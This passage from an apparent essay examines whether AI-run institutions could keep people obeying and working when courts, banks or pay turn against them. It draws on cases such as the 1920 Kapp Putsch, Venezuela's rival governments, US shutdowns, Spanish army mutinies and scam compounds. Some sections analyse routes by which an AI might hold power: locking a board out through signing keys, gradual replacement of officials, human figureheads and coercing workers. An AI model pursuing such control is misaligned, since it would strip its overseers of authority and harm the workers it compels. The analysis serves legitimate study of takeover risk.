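| A court voids the order, but her pay continues | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A court voids the order and her pay stops | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, the court ruling does more damage than the loss of pay, though different numbers could reverse that. Besides raising the confidence she needs, the ruling would probably lower the confidence she has (*p*), because she would expect other officials to follow the court.

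The institution could try to offset her doubts with money. In the normal case, an official who thinks the order has only a 10% chance of standing would want 25, instead of 1, if the institution paid her only when the order stood. If it paid her in advance and she could keep the money whatever happened, 2.5 would be enough. An advance payment never has to exceed *d*, the most she can lose by obeying. So a rich institution could buy a lot of obedience cheaply in a crisis, provided its bank still made transfers and the officials didn't expect to have to return the money.

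So far *p* has been fixed, but an order's chance of standing depends on how many people obey it. Suppose an agency has 100 officials. After a court rules against the agency, 20 refuse on principle, 25 will obey only if at least 75 of the 100 do, and the other 55 will obey only if at least half do. Eighty officials keep obeying, which meets both conditions, so the agency survives. Now suppose 30 refuse on principle, and the group that needs at least half shrinks to 45. Only 70 officials are left, so the 25 who need at least 75 stop too. That leaves 45, which is less than half, so they also stop, and the ten additional refusals have led everyone to stop obeying.

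The agency could easily replace the first few refusers. But once its officials doubt that it will be in charge next month, pay and contracts do little to help, because new recruits will have the same doubts. The fourth premise is weakest in this case. It is much safer when people object only to a particular piece of work, because the bank, the courts and the police then have no reason to doubt the institution itself.

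The model's largest omission is conscience. An official may refuse an order to evict a sick man even if she is certain that it will stand. If obeying places a moral burden *k* on her whether or not the order stands, she obeys only if her confidence that it will stand is at least (*d* + *k*)/(*w* + *c* + *d*). With the normal numbers, she must be certain if the moral burden is 3, and above 3 she always refuses. Conscience can also help the institution, because an official who believes in her duty may obey at great personal risk. The model also omits habit and any response between obedience and refusal, such as a nervous official pretending to lose the file for a week while she waits to see who wins.

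### Berlin, March 1920

When Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself German chancellor on 13 March 1920, he had armed men and held the capital but did not control the administration. The government had been disbanding the Freikorps, volunteer military units formed after the First World War, largely from returning soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent one of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, into Berlin to overthrow the government, and about 5,000 soldiers occupied the government district.

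The lawful government found that it had no one to enforce its authority. Defence minister Gustav Noske asked his generals to resist the putsch, and all but one or two refused. The ministers fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. Arnold Brecht, a chancellery official who travelled with them, recalls in an extract from his memoirs, *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), that somebody suggested on the way that soldiers should welcome them at the station, if possible with music. The ministers cancelled the request after somebody else asked whether the soldiers might arrest them instead.

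Brecht had stayed behind in the chancellery that morning. He remembered how bare the decrees of an earlier revolutionary government had looked without an official stamp, so he put the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied, "I know only Chancellor Bauer." The man pointed out that Brecht had once sworn an oath to the Kaiser and then worked for the republic. Brecht answered that the Kaiser's last chancellor had told officials to work for the new government, but nobody with authority had told them to work for Kapp. Then he left the building with the stamps.

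Brecht was applying Hart's rule of recognition under pressure. He accepted a change of ruler if the previous one had handed over the office, and he treated the armed men in the corridor as irrelevant. However, he told the story 46 years later and may have remembered his replies as better than they were.

Other people also stopped working, in a general strike that began in Berlin on the Sunday and reached the whole country on the Monday, according to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider 2021). Twelve million people took part. Trains, trams, postal deliveries and telephone exchanges stopped. Berlin's electricity, gas and water also failed, according to the documentary archive GHDI. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay out wages for the rebel soldiers.

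Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, and when their leader Carl Legien declined, Kapp announced that strike leaders and pickets would face a firing squad. Soldiers did shoot at strikers in several towns, but the strike held, and Kapp gave up on 17 March. In terms of the model, he had raised *c* after *p* had already fallen. Raising *c* from 2 to 10 lowers the confidence an official needs from 0.5 to about 0.21, but by then probably few people in Berlin gave Kapp even a one-in-five chance.

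Historians agree that both the strike and the officials mattered, but weigh them differently. Schneider gives the strike the main credit, writing that the unions saved democracy with it. Brecht gives equal weight to the strike, the loyalty of most of the senior ministry officials and the shallowness of the coup. Each has some reason to favour his own side, since Brecht was one of the loyal officials and Schneider used to run the archive of a foundation close to the Social Democrats. Other accounts describe many of the senior officials as sympathetic to the coup but waiting to see who would win.

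The order of events gives Brecht's view some support. He refused Kapp on the Saturday morning, when people were still going to work unaware of the coup, so the strike can't explain his refusal. But the strike may well explain why undecided officials didn't join Kapp on the Monday. We can't tell how long the ministries would have held out if the trains had kept running.

Hedging was common even near the top. Otto Meissner, who worked for President Ebert, obtained letters of recommendation from both sides to get his car through the checkpoints. Once he showed his Kapp papers to a group of Communists by mistake and had to talk his way out. In the eastern provinces, a substantial number of officials did follow Kapp. Schneider counts 94 senior administrators whom Prussia removed for being willing to obey the rebels. These officials had misjudged *p* and so incurred *d*.

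Kapp's failure supports part of the argument about AI. He had far more physical capability than an AI with a bank account, but without accepted authority he couldn't run even the postal service. However, his soldiers needed wages, which is why the Reichsbank's refusal to give him money mattered. Autonomous weapons wouldn't have needed wages, but they couldn't have run the telephone exchanges either.

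### Venezuela from 2019

Juan Guaidó had the opposite problem. In January 2019, Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly deemed President Nicolás Maduro's re-election invalid, and its leader, Guaidó, declared himself acting president. The United States and about 60 other countries recognised him. His side gained control of state property abroad, including the American oil refiner Citgo. Because the British government recognised Guaidó, English courts kept Maduro's officials from withdrawing nearly $2 billion in Venezuelan gold from the Bank of England.

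Inside the country, the ministries and the army continued to obey Maduro. Guaidó offered an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides, which in the model reduces the penalty for backing the wrong man. On 30 April 2019 he appeared near an air base in Caracas and called for an uprising. Several dozen soldiers joined him and the head of the intelligence service broke with Maduro, but most of the army stayed loyal. The opposition itself dissolved his interim government at the start of 2023.

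Guaidó could get some money to people in Venezuela. In 2020, his team used state funds that the United States had frozen to offer tens of thousands of health workers $100 a month for three months through an online payment service. The authorities then blocked the service's website. A nurse could accept the money and still take her orders from a hospital that Maduro's health ministry ran, so the payments didn't let Guaidó direct her work.

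Legal recognition may still matter. Maduro could imprison officers who defected, and many senior officers profited from the posts he gave them, so fear and self-interest may be enough to explain their loyalty, whether or not they believed he had a right to rule. But the case does show that courts and banks in London or New York can give someone a state's money without giving them control of the state. An AI-run company might be in a similar position if its registration and accounts were in one country and its mines were in another.

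Guaidó and Kapp, however, were newcomers, so officials could refuse them by continuing to do what they had done the day before. If an AI had approved a ministry's payments for ten years, officials would be used to acting on its approvals, and people who wanted to resist it would need to persuade them to change their routine. The AI would be in the position of Maduro, or of the government Kapp tried to overthrow. Slow replacement may therefore secure more obedience than any amount of money spent in a crisis, because officials never face a morning when they have to choose whom to obey, as Brecht did.

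### What could make people stop obeying an AI-run institution

If an AI ran a government agency and kept issuing demands after a court had found them unlawful, each official would have to decide whether to follow the software or the court. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated comparisons of tax and benefit records to demand money from welfare recipients, often by assuming that people had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Staff ran it for years despite legal doubts. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that one of these debts was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. Nobody had to send police into the agency, because the ministers in charge accepted the legal outcome.

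A determined institution can also yield to a court and later reach the same goal by a method the court accepts. In 1952, South Africa's highest court struck down a law that removed mixed-race voters from the common electoral roll. Parliament responded by making itself a court with the power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too. Hart cites this dispute as an early sign of officials disagreeing over the rule of recognition. The government eventually enlarged the Senate with its own supporters, which gave it the majority it needed to change the constitution, and the court upheld the result. An AI with good lawyers and enough support in the legislature might overcome a ruling in the same way.

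People might also discover that the human who signs for the institution never reads what he signs. The contracts may well remain valid, but the staff would have reason to ask Brecht's question about who had told them to work for the AI. An honest answer might satisfy them if the board had openly handed the work to the AI, much as the Kaiser's last chancellor handed over his. If a director had only pretended to make the decisions, they would wonder what else he had misled them about.

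The hardest case is probably when rival parties claim control of the institution. In June 2020, the board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu was still the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which Chinese companies use to authorise documents. He refused to leave and kept running the company for almost two years, until the authorities in Shenzhen registered new representatives in 2022.

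An AI that controlled the signing keys and administrator passwords of an AI-run company could lock out the board in seconds, without holding any physical stamps. Suppliers who received correctly signed orders would probably keep delivering for a while. Wu's case suggests that such a lockout might last a long time if local officials were slow to act. It also shows that a registry or bank could end the lockout by recognising new signatures, which would make the old keys worthless. To keep control, the AI would need people inside those bodies to take its side.

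### How willing people are to accept AI decisions in government

In *European Tech Insights*, a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI with access to their data. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were opposed. These numbers are probably a better measure of how people feel about their politicians than of what they would do if an AI raised their taxes. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a lot since.

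People seem to care a lot about which task the AI does. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 70% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but respondents were far less willing to give it a role in deciding how to govern the country. An AI that flags suspicious claims might therefore meet little resistance, even if its flags determined in practice who got paid.

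Hume noticed a similar unevenness in human rulers' power in *Of the Origin of Government*. The sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but couldn't impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax at will but would have endangered himself by attacking individuals. Each had enormous power where people were used to it. So a survey that asks whether people accept AI in government as a whole may miss the more important question of whether they accept it for the particular thing it is about to do.

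*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants in Germany read about EU budget decisions made by politicians alone, as they are now, by an AI alone, or by politicians using an AI's proposals. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated the mixed arrangement about as highly on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see decisions by an AI alone as illegitimate.

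This helps an institution that keeps a human as its public face. But it could lose that advantage if people learned that the politicians approved everything, because the arrangement would start to look like rule by AI alone. The surveys and the experiment measured opinions when participants had nothing at stake. If the model is right, an official who disapproves of AI may still obey when she expects her colleagues to, and one who approves may stop when she expects them to stop. There is much less evidence about these expectations than about opinions.

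### Rare crises and human figureheads

Such crises are rare. Most companies never have two rival boards, and most officials are never confronted by an armed man. This supports the case for indirect command in routine operation. A human-run company would also suffer if a court voided its directors' appointments. An AI could make crises rarer by gauging opinion carefully and withdrawing orders likely to provoke them, as sensible governments do.

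But a crisis could affect AI-run institutions all at once, which seldom happens to human-run ones. If a court finds that one human director's appointment was invalid, directors elsewhere can carry on. A ruling by the highest court that AI systems can't lawfully dismiss employees would affect every AI-run employer in the country on the same day, and their lawyers, suppliers and banks would all hear about it. Similar institutions that could normally lend each other money or staff would all be in trouble.

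The other reply is that a human figurehead can keep the institution legitimate. Brecht's comparison of 1920 with 1932 and 1933, when Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler became chancellor, is strong evidence for this. Most of the ministry officials supported the constitutional president in both periods. In 1920 this meant resisting Kapp, but in the 1930s the president had appointed the new chancellors, so the same loyalty worked in their favour. Schneider writes that Kapp's failure taught the republic's enemies to avoid an open coup and wear down democracy from within. Appointment by the president removed the objection that Brecht had made in 1920, but it wasn't the only difference. By 1933, mass unemployment and a divided labour movement had also made another general strike unrealistic.

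However, the figurehead still holds the authority he lends. King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy appointed Benito Mussolini prime minister in 1922 and largely left him to run the country for two decades. On 25 July 1943, when Italy was losing the war and Mussolini's own party council had turned against him, the king dismissed him. Police arrested Mussolini as he left their meeting, and his own armed militia did almost nothing to free him.

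## Work that is unpaid

In Berlin in 1920, officials had to decide whose orders to follow. Staff can also go unpaid even when everyone agrees who is in charge.

People work without pay for different reasons. A nurse whose hospital has missed two paydays may keep working while she waits for the money she was promised, and a father cooks dinner for his children without expecting any. Neither would do so if people worked only for money. Whether staff like the nurse stay matters to an AI-run institution because a bank or a court can cut off its budget. Work like the father's also matters, because no budget directs it.

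### Late wages in Russia

In the 1990s, millions of Russians kept going to work for employers that paid them months late. According to official figures cited in Earle and Sabirianova's *How Late to Pay?* (2002), some 66,100 firms owed their workers about $8 billion at the start of 1998, or around three months' salary per employee. In a national household survey, about 40% of employees had overdue wages in 1994 and 1995, and about 60% in 1996. Of those with overdue wages in both 1994 and 1995, 89% still had them a year later.

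Most of these people were paid late rather than not at all. Employers normally put each payment towards the oldest debt, so someone with three months of arrears might have received a wage in most months, always for work done three months earlier. The delay still cost them money. Between September 1994 and September 1996 the average wage rose 235% in roubles but its purchasing power fell 21%, so prices must have roughly quadrupled. At that average rate, a wage paid three months late bought about a sixth less.

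Earle and Sabirianova give several reasons why workers stayed at firms that paid them late. Many lived in towns with one large employer, and moving was expensive. Some received benefits from the firm besides wages. Courts did little to enforce wage claims, so anyone who quit generally lost the wages they were owed. A new employer might well pay late too.

Suppose a fitter earns $100 a month on paper and his factory owes him $300. He thinks he has an even chance of getting the $300 if he stays and one chance in ten if he leaves, so leaving costs him $120 on average. He also expects the factory to pay only half of his future wages. If another employer in town pays in full, he gains $50 a month by moving and makes up his loss in less than three months. If he expects the other employer to pay 60%, he gains $10 a month and needs a year to make up the loss, and if he expects it to pay half, he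 never does.

The survey fits this reasoning. People with larger arrears were more likely to move to a new job where fewer than about 60% of local employees had overdue wages, and less likely to where the share was higher. The same two economists, Earle and Sabirianova Peter, later found in *Complementarity and Custom in Wage Contract Violation* (2009) that late payment by neighbouring employers also reduced the other costs of paying late, including those from workers' effort, strikes and legal penalties. Late payment could therefore continue in a region after the original shortage of money had passed.

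Some firms that paid wages late probably had the money to pay on time. In 1996, 54% of employees at firms that had grown by more than 10% in a year had overdue wages. Managers who delayed the payroll could lend the cash to the government, which paid between 30% and 150% interest on short-term bills. An AI instructed to maximise profit might find the same opportunity.

The survey recorded who had a job and what their employer owed them, so it is weaker evidence of how much work they did. Many workers also protested. Schools accounted for most of Russia's recorded strikes in the late 1990s, so caring about their work didn't necessarily stop people from striking.

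### Controllers and airport screeners in the United States

Congress let government funding lapse on 1 October 2025, and air traffic controllers had to work without pay for the 43 days of the shutdown. They had much better reason than the Russians to expect their money, because a 2019 law guarantees federal employees back pay once a shutdown ends (Skores and Luhby, 2026, *TSA workers grapple with loss of first paycheck*).

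US air traffic controllers missed their first full paycheque on 28 October. Three days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said nearly half of its major facilities were short of staff. Nearly 90% of controllers at New York-area facilities were absent, according to the FAA statement in Fortune (2025). Funk (2025) reports in *Trump's FAA punishes most of nation's air traffic workers* that some controllers had taken second jobs and others couldn't afford the petrol or child care they needed to get to work.

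The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports by 4% from 7 November and by 6% from 11 November, according to AAAE's *FAA to Terminate Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*. It had planned to raise the cut to 10%, but staffing recovered first. PBS reported that airlines had cancelled more than 10,100 flights by then.

Afterwards, the government gave $10,000 bonuses to controllers and technicians with perfect attendance, and only 311 of the controllers' union's more than 10,000 members qualified. That number makes the absences look worse than they were, because many people will miss a shift through illness in any 43 days.

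The timing of the recovery is more informative, because staffing improved a great deal before anyone received back pay. The FAA counts "staffing triggers", which are reports that a facility is short of controllers. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that these fell from 81 on Monday 10 November to four on Tuesday, according to Flying's *Duffy Doubles Down on Trump's ATC Bonuses, Vows 'Action' for Sick-Outs*. The FAA later dated the record of 81 to the Saturday, but on either date the improvement came before the government reopened on Wednesday. The Senate had passed a bill to restore funding on Monday, which made payment look close. But President Trump also threatened that day to dock the pay of absent controllers, and we can't separate the two effects.

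After a four-day partial shutdown in early February 2026, a third funding lapse began on 14 February. It affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted 75 days. Roughly 50,000 Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers, who screen airline passengers, worked without pay for about six weeks of it. The share who missed work rose from the usual 2% or so to a peak of 12.4% on 27 March, according to CBS News' *TSA officer absence levels still elevated at some airports*. More than 510 officers, about 1%, had quit by the end of March.

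After six weeks, nearly nine in ten officers still turned up. This is strong evidence that work doesn't stop when pay stops, at least over a month or two and with a legal promise of repayment. Some airports did much worse than the average, though. At Baltimore's airport, 38.5% of officers were absent one Sunday, and passengers in Houston and Atlanta had waited for hours (Hurley 2026, *6 weeks, 3 missed paychecks and hourslong lines*).

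Some officers stayed because other jobs were scarce, as some workers had in Russia. A local union leader in Idaho said that many more officers would have left if other employers had been hiring, according to Newsmax's *TSA Staffing Crisis Threatens Passenger Air Travel* (2026). He was speaking for workers in a dispute, but he had no obvious reason to understate their loyalty.

Another officer, Pasqual Contreras, ran out of petrol money for his two-hour round trip to the Phoenix airport. He told CBS News that he would be back at his checkpoint the next day because the first back pay had reached his account. The promise of back pay gives people a reason to stay, but even those who trust it completely need cash, savings or credit to keep working until it arrives.

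In October 2026 the TSA asked companies about a service that would advance promised wages to its staff during a shutdown and could run for at least 120 days before the government repaid anything. Percival (2026), in *TSA explores shutdown pay advances that could carry fees for workers*, notes that staff might have to pay fees. A lender would offer this service because the US government nearly always pays eventually.

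On 23 March the government also sent immigration agents to 14 airports, which it could do because Congress had funded their agency separately. An AI-run company with all its money in one frozen account would have nobody to send.

### Soldiers who collected their own pay

Controllers and fitters can stop working or leave. Armed men can also take what their employer owes them.

Philip II of Spain fought the Dutch Revolt with the Army of Flanders, which cost more than he could reliably raise. Geoffrey Parker's *The Army of Flanders and the Spanish Road* (1972) describes more than 45 mutinies between 1572 and 1607. In most of them, the men threw out their officers, elected a leader, seized a town and made the surrounding district support them until the government paid their back wages. Many then returned to the war. Soldiers probably served for so long without pay partly because they knew from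 experience that they could collect it later.

In September 1575, Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers, and the Genoese among them stopped moving his money to the Netherlands. He still had income, including silver from America, but could no longer get enough of it to his troops. The following July, unpaid Spanish soldiers who had just won a nine-month siege mutinied and seized the town of Aalst. On 4 November they joined other Spanish troops in sacking Antwerp, one of the richest cities in Europe, and killed thousands of people. Four days later, provinces that had stayed loyal to Philip signed an agreement with the rebel provinces to drive his soldiers out.

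Nobody had questioned Philip's right to command the army, but he lost control of it because he couldn't pay soldiers who were able to seize what they were owed. An AI-run institution would be most at risk from the same kind of employee. An unpaid bricklayer can usually do no worse than leave the wall unfinished, but an unpaid guard can steal from the warehouse he guards. The fourth premise relies on guards and other enforcers to compel everyone else.

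A rival can also take over unpaid soldiers. In 1603, mutineers from the same Spanish army who had occupied Hoogstraten accepted the protection of Maurice of Nassau, the enemy commander. They returned to the Spanish side after it met their demands.

### When wages arrive but buy nothing

A government that prints its own money can meet any payroll, but inflation can make the wages nearly worthless. In *On the Measurement of Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation* (2009), Steve Hanke and Alex Kwok estimate that prices in Zimbabwe were doubling about once a day in November 2008. Teachers and nurses still had their posts and salaries, but a month's pay might not cover the bus fare to work. Harare's main public hospitals shut most of their wards during a cholera epidemic. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported that school attendance had dropped from over 80% to about 20% by the end of the year.

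Back pay couldn't help here, because a salary that bought little in November would be worthless by Christmas. In real terms, the salary had fallen so low that almost no one would work for it.

In February 2009 Zimbabwe's new power-sharing government began paying each civil servant an allowance of 100 US dollars a month, and many teachers returned within weeks. The ministries and posts were largely the same as before, so the usable money probably explains much of the return. But political violence around the 2008 elections had also driven many teachers away, and the new government brought some hope of safety.

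A few people keep working with no prospect of useful pay. During the German siege of Leningrad, scientists at the city's plant institute guarded a collection of seeds, and several starved to death rather than eat its rice and grain. They were loyal to the collection, whatever they thought of the government that employed them and had imprisoned their former director, Nikolai Vavilov. An AI-run hospital might benefit from similar loyalty, since nurses may stay for the patients even if they distrust the management. But those nurses would have no reason to obey an order unrelated to the patients.

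### Work that nobody pays for

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (2018) that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and household work every day, equal to two billion people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Women do about three quarters of it. At each country's minimum wage, all of this work would be worth $11 trillion a year, or 9% of the world's output. The dollar figure would be much higher at professional carers' wages. The estimate is based on time-use surveys from 64 countries, and some of the surveys are old.

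Volunteering adds a much smaller amount to this total. A survey by the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the US agency for national service, found that 75.7 million Americans volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2023. They gave almost five billion hours, about as much as 2.5 million people working full time for a year.

Counted by the hour, most of the world's physical work may well be unpaid, which is a problem for the premise that most physical work is done in response to pay, contracts or lawful orders. About 3.3 billion people had jobs in 2018. If they worked 43 hours a week on average, they did roughly 20 billion hours of paid work a day, not much more than the 16.4 billion hours of unpaid work. Many of the paid hours were spent at desks, whereas cooking, washing and lifting a child out of the bath are nearly all physical. The premise is safer if it covers only the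 physical work that organisations already buy, such as building warehouses.

An AI-run institution doesn't need to direct unpaid work as long as that work continues. A father will cook dinner whether a human or an AI runs the firm that employs him, and the firm benefits because he comes to work fed. But some of the TSA officers who stayed at home did so because they could no longer pay anyone to mind their children. The government had depended on babysitters whom it didn't employ and couldn't order back to work.

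Money can buy substitutes for some of this work, such as nurseries and care homes. But replacing all of it would take two billion full-time workers, well over half of everyone who now has a job, and those workers have children and elderly parents too. A lot of care also comes in pieces that are hard to buy, such as the five minutes at 3 a.m. when a child has a nightmare and usually wants one particular person.

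### Does payment drive out goodwill?

Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that when an institution needs volunteers, offering them money can backfire. He compared Britain, where people gave blood without pay, with the United States, where many sold it. He claimed that payment discouraged people from giving and attracted sellers with a reason to hide their illnesses. His comparison couldn't settle whether payment discouraged giving, because the two countries differ in much besides how they collect blood.

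In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested whether paying people makes them less willing to give blood. They invited 262 people in Sweden to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when offered no payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the $7 to charity instead. Payment had no significant effect on men. Only about 50 women received each offer, so the actual drop could be much smaller or larger than the 22 percentage points measured.

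Larger studies of real donations, however, mostly find that rewards increase giving. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012). Drives that offered gifts such as T-shirts or coupons collected about 15 to 20% more blood, although part of the gain came from donors who would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby. A year later, in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, they reviewed field studies of 19 rewards and found that 18 had increased donations. These rewards were mostly gifts, vouchers and time off rather than cash, which may make them feel less like a wage. Claudia Niza and colleagues pooled seven studies in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (2013) and found no clear effect.

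Titmuss was therefore wrong if he meant that rewards generally reduce donations, but small payments can lead people to do less. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report an experiment with Israeli school pupils who collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs of pupils raised 239 shekels on average. Pairs who received 1% of what they raised, paid from the researchers' funds, raised 154, and those who received 10% raised 219. An AI that offered flood volunteers a dollar an hour might get less help than one that asked for help without offering pay.

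Goodwill may also be slow to return after the money goes. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. If volunteers respond similarly, an AI-run charity that started paying them could lose their help altogether if its account were frozen. That is a guess, since the study looked at people who were paying money rather than receiving it.

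### If an AI-run hospital couldn't pay

If a court froze the bank account of a hospital whose AI handles the budget, rota and purchasing, most of the staff would probably still come in on the first payday after the ruling. They would have patients halfway through treatment, they would expect the dispute to end, and leaving might make their wages harder to recover. The TSA's experience suggests that they could keep working unpaid for several weeks, but an act of Congress guaranteed the TSA officers' back pay. The hospital's staff would want a comparable promise from someone with separate funds, like the one Andon Labs gave the attendants at Andon Market.

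The hospital would lose the ability to replace staff much sooner than it would lose the staff it has. Existing staff have a reason to stay because they are owed wages, but a new nurse would have no back pay to wait for. An agency that supplies temporary nurses would ask for payment in advance. The AI could still issue a rota, but it couldn't fill the gaps in it or offer a bonus for unpleasant extra work. In the model of an official's choice, its orders would now have to rely on the penalty for refusing, and dismissal is a weak threat when the job doesn't pay.

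If the account still worked but people doubted that it would next month, the hospital could partly reassure them by paying weekly or in advance. That would use up its cash faster at the same time as suppliers stopped giving it credit. If the currency had become worthless, an AI that held dollars or medicines could pay with those. An AI with all its savings in a cryptocurrency that nobody wanted any more would have only worthless money to pay with, as Zimbabwe's education ministry did in 2008.

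How long unpaid staff stay also depends on whether other employers are paying. If only this hospital stopped paying, its nurses could move to one that paid on time, as Russians with overdue wages tended to do where late payment was less common. If a single ruling froze the accounts of every AI-run hospital in the region, many nurses would have nowhere better to go, and each hospital might keep its staff for longer. But the ruling would also make nurses less confident of ever being paid, so this advantage might not last.

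The nurses keep working because they want their unpaid wages and want their patients looked after, and neither reason depends on the AI. If the court appointed a human administrator with enough money to pay them what they were owed, they would have little reason to keep following the AI's rota, and the administrator could be running the wards by the next shift.

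## Work that is coerced

Some workers can't quit, even if they aren't paid. The ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work that a person does "under the menace of any penalty" and has not volunteered to do. The ILO counts the loss of rights or privileges as a penalty, so the threat need not be violent. The convention exempts military service, ordinary civic duties, emergencies and some prison labour, so a government can compel quite a lot of work by lawful order without breaching it.

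UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports the latest global estimate, which is that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That is less than 1% of the number of people with jobs. Captives are hard to count, so the true figure could be quite different, but forced labour probably barely weakens the premise that people do most physical work for pay, under contract or on lawful orders.

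Coerced work matters for the premise that an AI can replace or compel those who refuse. An AI-run institution that ran out of willing workers would have to stop unwilling ones from leaving. Higher pay won't keep someone who wants to leave at any wage, so the institution seems to need physical force, such as a locked gate. But it may not need to own the gate or employ the guards if somebody else will supply them.

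### Why employers use force as well as pay

In most economic models of work, an employee who dislikes the terms leaves. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can make leaving worse for the employee. The employer chooses both a wage and an amount of coercion, called "guns", which includes armed guards, confiscated identity papers, strikebreakers and courts that favour employers.

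The employer first pays for the coercion and offers the worker a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker can accept or run away. If she runs, she gets what she could have elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to her before she escapes. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely.

Suppose a coerced worker succeeds at eight jobs out of ten. Each extra dollar of harm that her employer can threaten lets him pay her a dollar less for each success, which saves him an average of 80 cents per job. With a worker who succeeds at four jobs out of ten, it saves him only 40 cents. More effort makes success more likely, so employers who want a lot of effort gain the most from coercion.

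The model predicts that an employer will use less coercion on a worker who has better alternatives. The employer must pay her more each time she succeeds, and therefore settles for less effort from her and has less to gain from threats.

A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which gives employers more reason to coerce them, but it also raises the wages workers could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less worthwhile. If a plague added $30 to what an employer earned from each success and $20 to what the worker could get by leaving, coercion would increase. If the amounts were reversed, it would fall. This may help to explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death, while landlords in eastern Europe later tightened it when they too were short of labour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in the east the loss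 of population raised farm prices more than it improved the peasants' alternatives.

If an AI ran only one company in a region, workers could go elsewhere, and judging by the model, the company would gain little from coercing them. If AI systems ran most of the region's employers and all of them used coercion, a worker who escaped one would probably end up at another. Her alternatives would be worse, so each employer would gain more from threatening her.

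A coerced worker has little reason to learn skills that only her present employer can use, because he would coerce her more if she became more valuable to him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may be why coercion is common in simple, exhausting work and rare in work that needs care. An AI-run institution might therefore get a lot out of coerced labourers in a quarry, but coercion would probably work less well for anaesthetists.

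Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model leaves out the armed people who enforce coercion. In the model, the employer buys coercion at a price that depends partly on what the law permits, and nobody has to decide whether to shoot. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that employers often act together to coerce workers, through the police and the courts, instead of each paying for their own guards.

### Scam compounds

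The online fraud industry in South-East Asia shows how much force it can take to hold people who want to leave. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the industry. Recruiters deceived most of them about the job or the conditions. About three quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region, and some cover more than 500 acres, with their own supermarkets and casinos.

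The workers send messages to strangers, posing as lovers or investment advisers, and their bosses direct them mainly with quotas. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes a Thai man who had to bring in $9,500 a day. If he fell short, the bosses could fine him, beat him or sell him to another compound. An AI could easily set such quotas, write the scripts and check the takings. It could probably also send most of the messages, so an AI-run compound might not need the captives.

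High walls topped with barbed wire, armed guards and locked gates keep the captives in. Their bosses confiscate their passports and present them with contracts after they arrive, then add fines and invented debts. One Sri Lankan man described being immersed for hours in a "water prison" for missing his monthly target. The bosses also make captives commit some of the violence. They ordered one Bangladeshi man to beat his fellow workers, and he presumably obeyed only because armed men were nearby.

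The bosses rely partly on force that others control. In September 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on nine people who operated at Shwe Kokko, a scam centre in Myanmar, under the protection of a militia called the Karen National Army. Some victims told OHCHR that police officers entered their compounds and took payments from the managers. Someone with money can therefore pay a militia for protection and pay the police not to intervene, at least where the state is weak or corrupt.

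OHCHR based its account mainly on remote interviews with 19 victims and statements from several dozen others. People who escape and agree to talk may have had worse experiences or better luck than those who remain. But satellite images show the compounds, and the release of thousands of people at a time makes it unlikely that the interviews describe only a few isolated cases.

### Sponsorship in the Gulf states

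An employer can keep workers from leaving without physically confining them if the state will deport those who leave. Under *kafala*, the sponsorship system that Gulf states have used for most of their migrant workers, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer who acts as his sponsor. Traditionally, he needed the sponsor's consent to change jobs and, in some countries, to go home. If he walked out, the sponsor could report him for absconding. He then lost his right to stay, and the police could detain and deport him.

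Suppose a Nepali labourer has borrowed $3,000 to pay a recruiter. His sponsor pays him $250 a month, and a firm across the road would pay $350. If he were free to change employers, he would leave unless his sponsor matched the offer. But if leaving means deportation to Nepal, where he could earn $120 a month and would still owe most of the $3,000, he stays for $250 without the sponsor hiring any guards.

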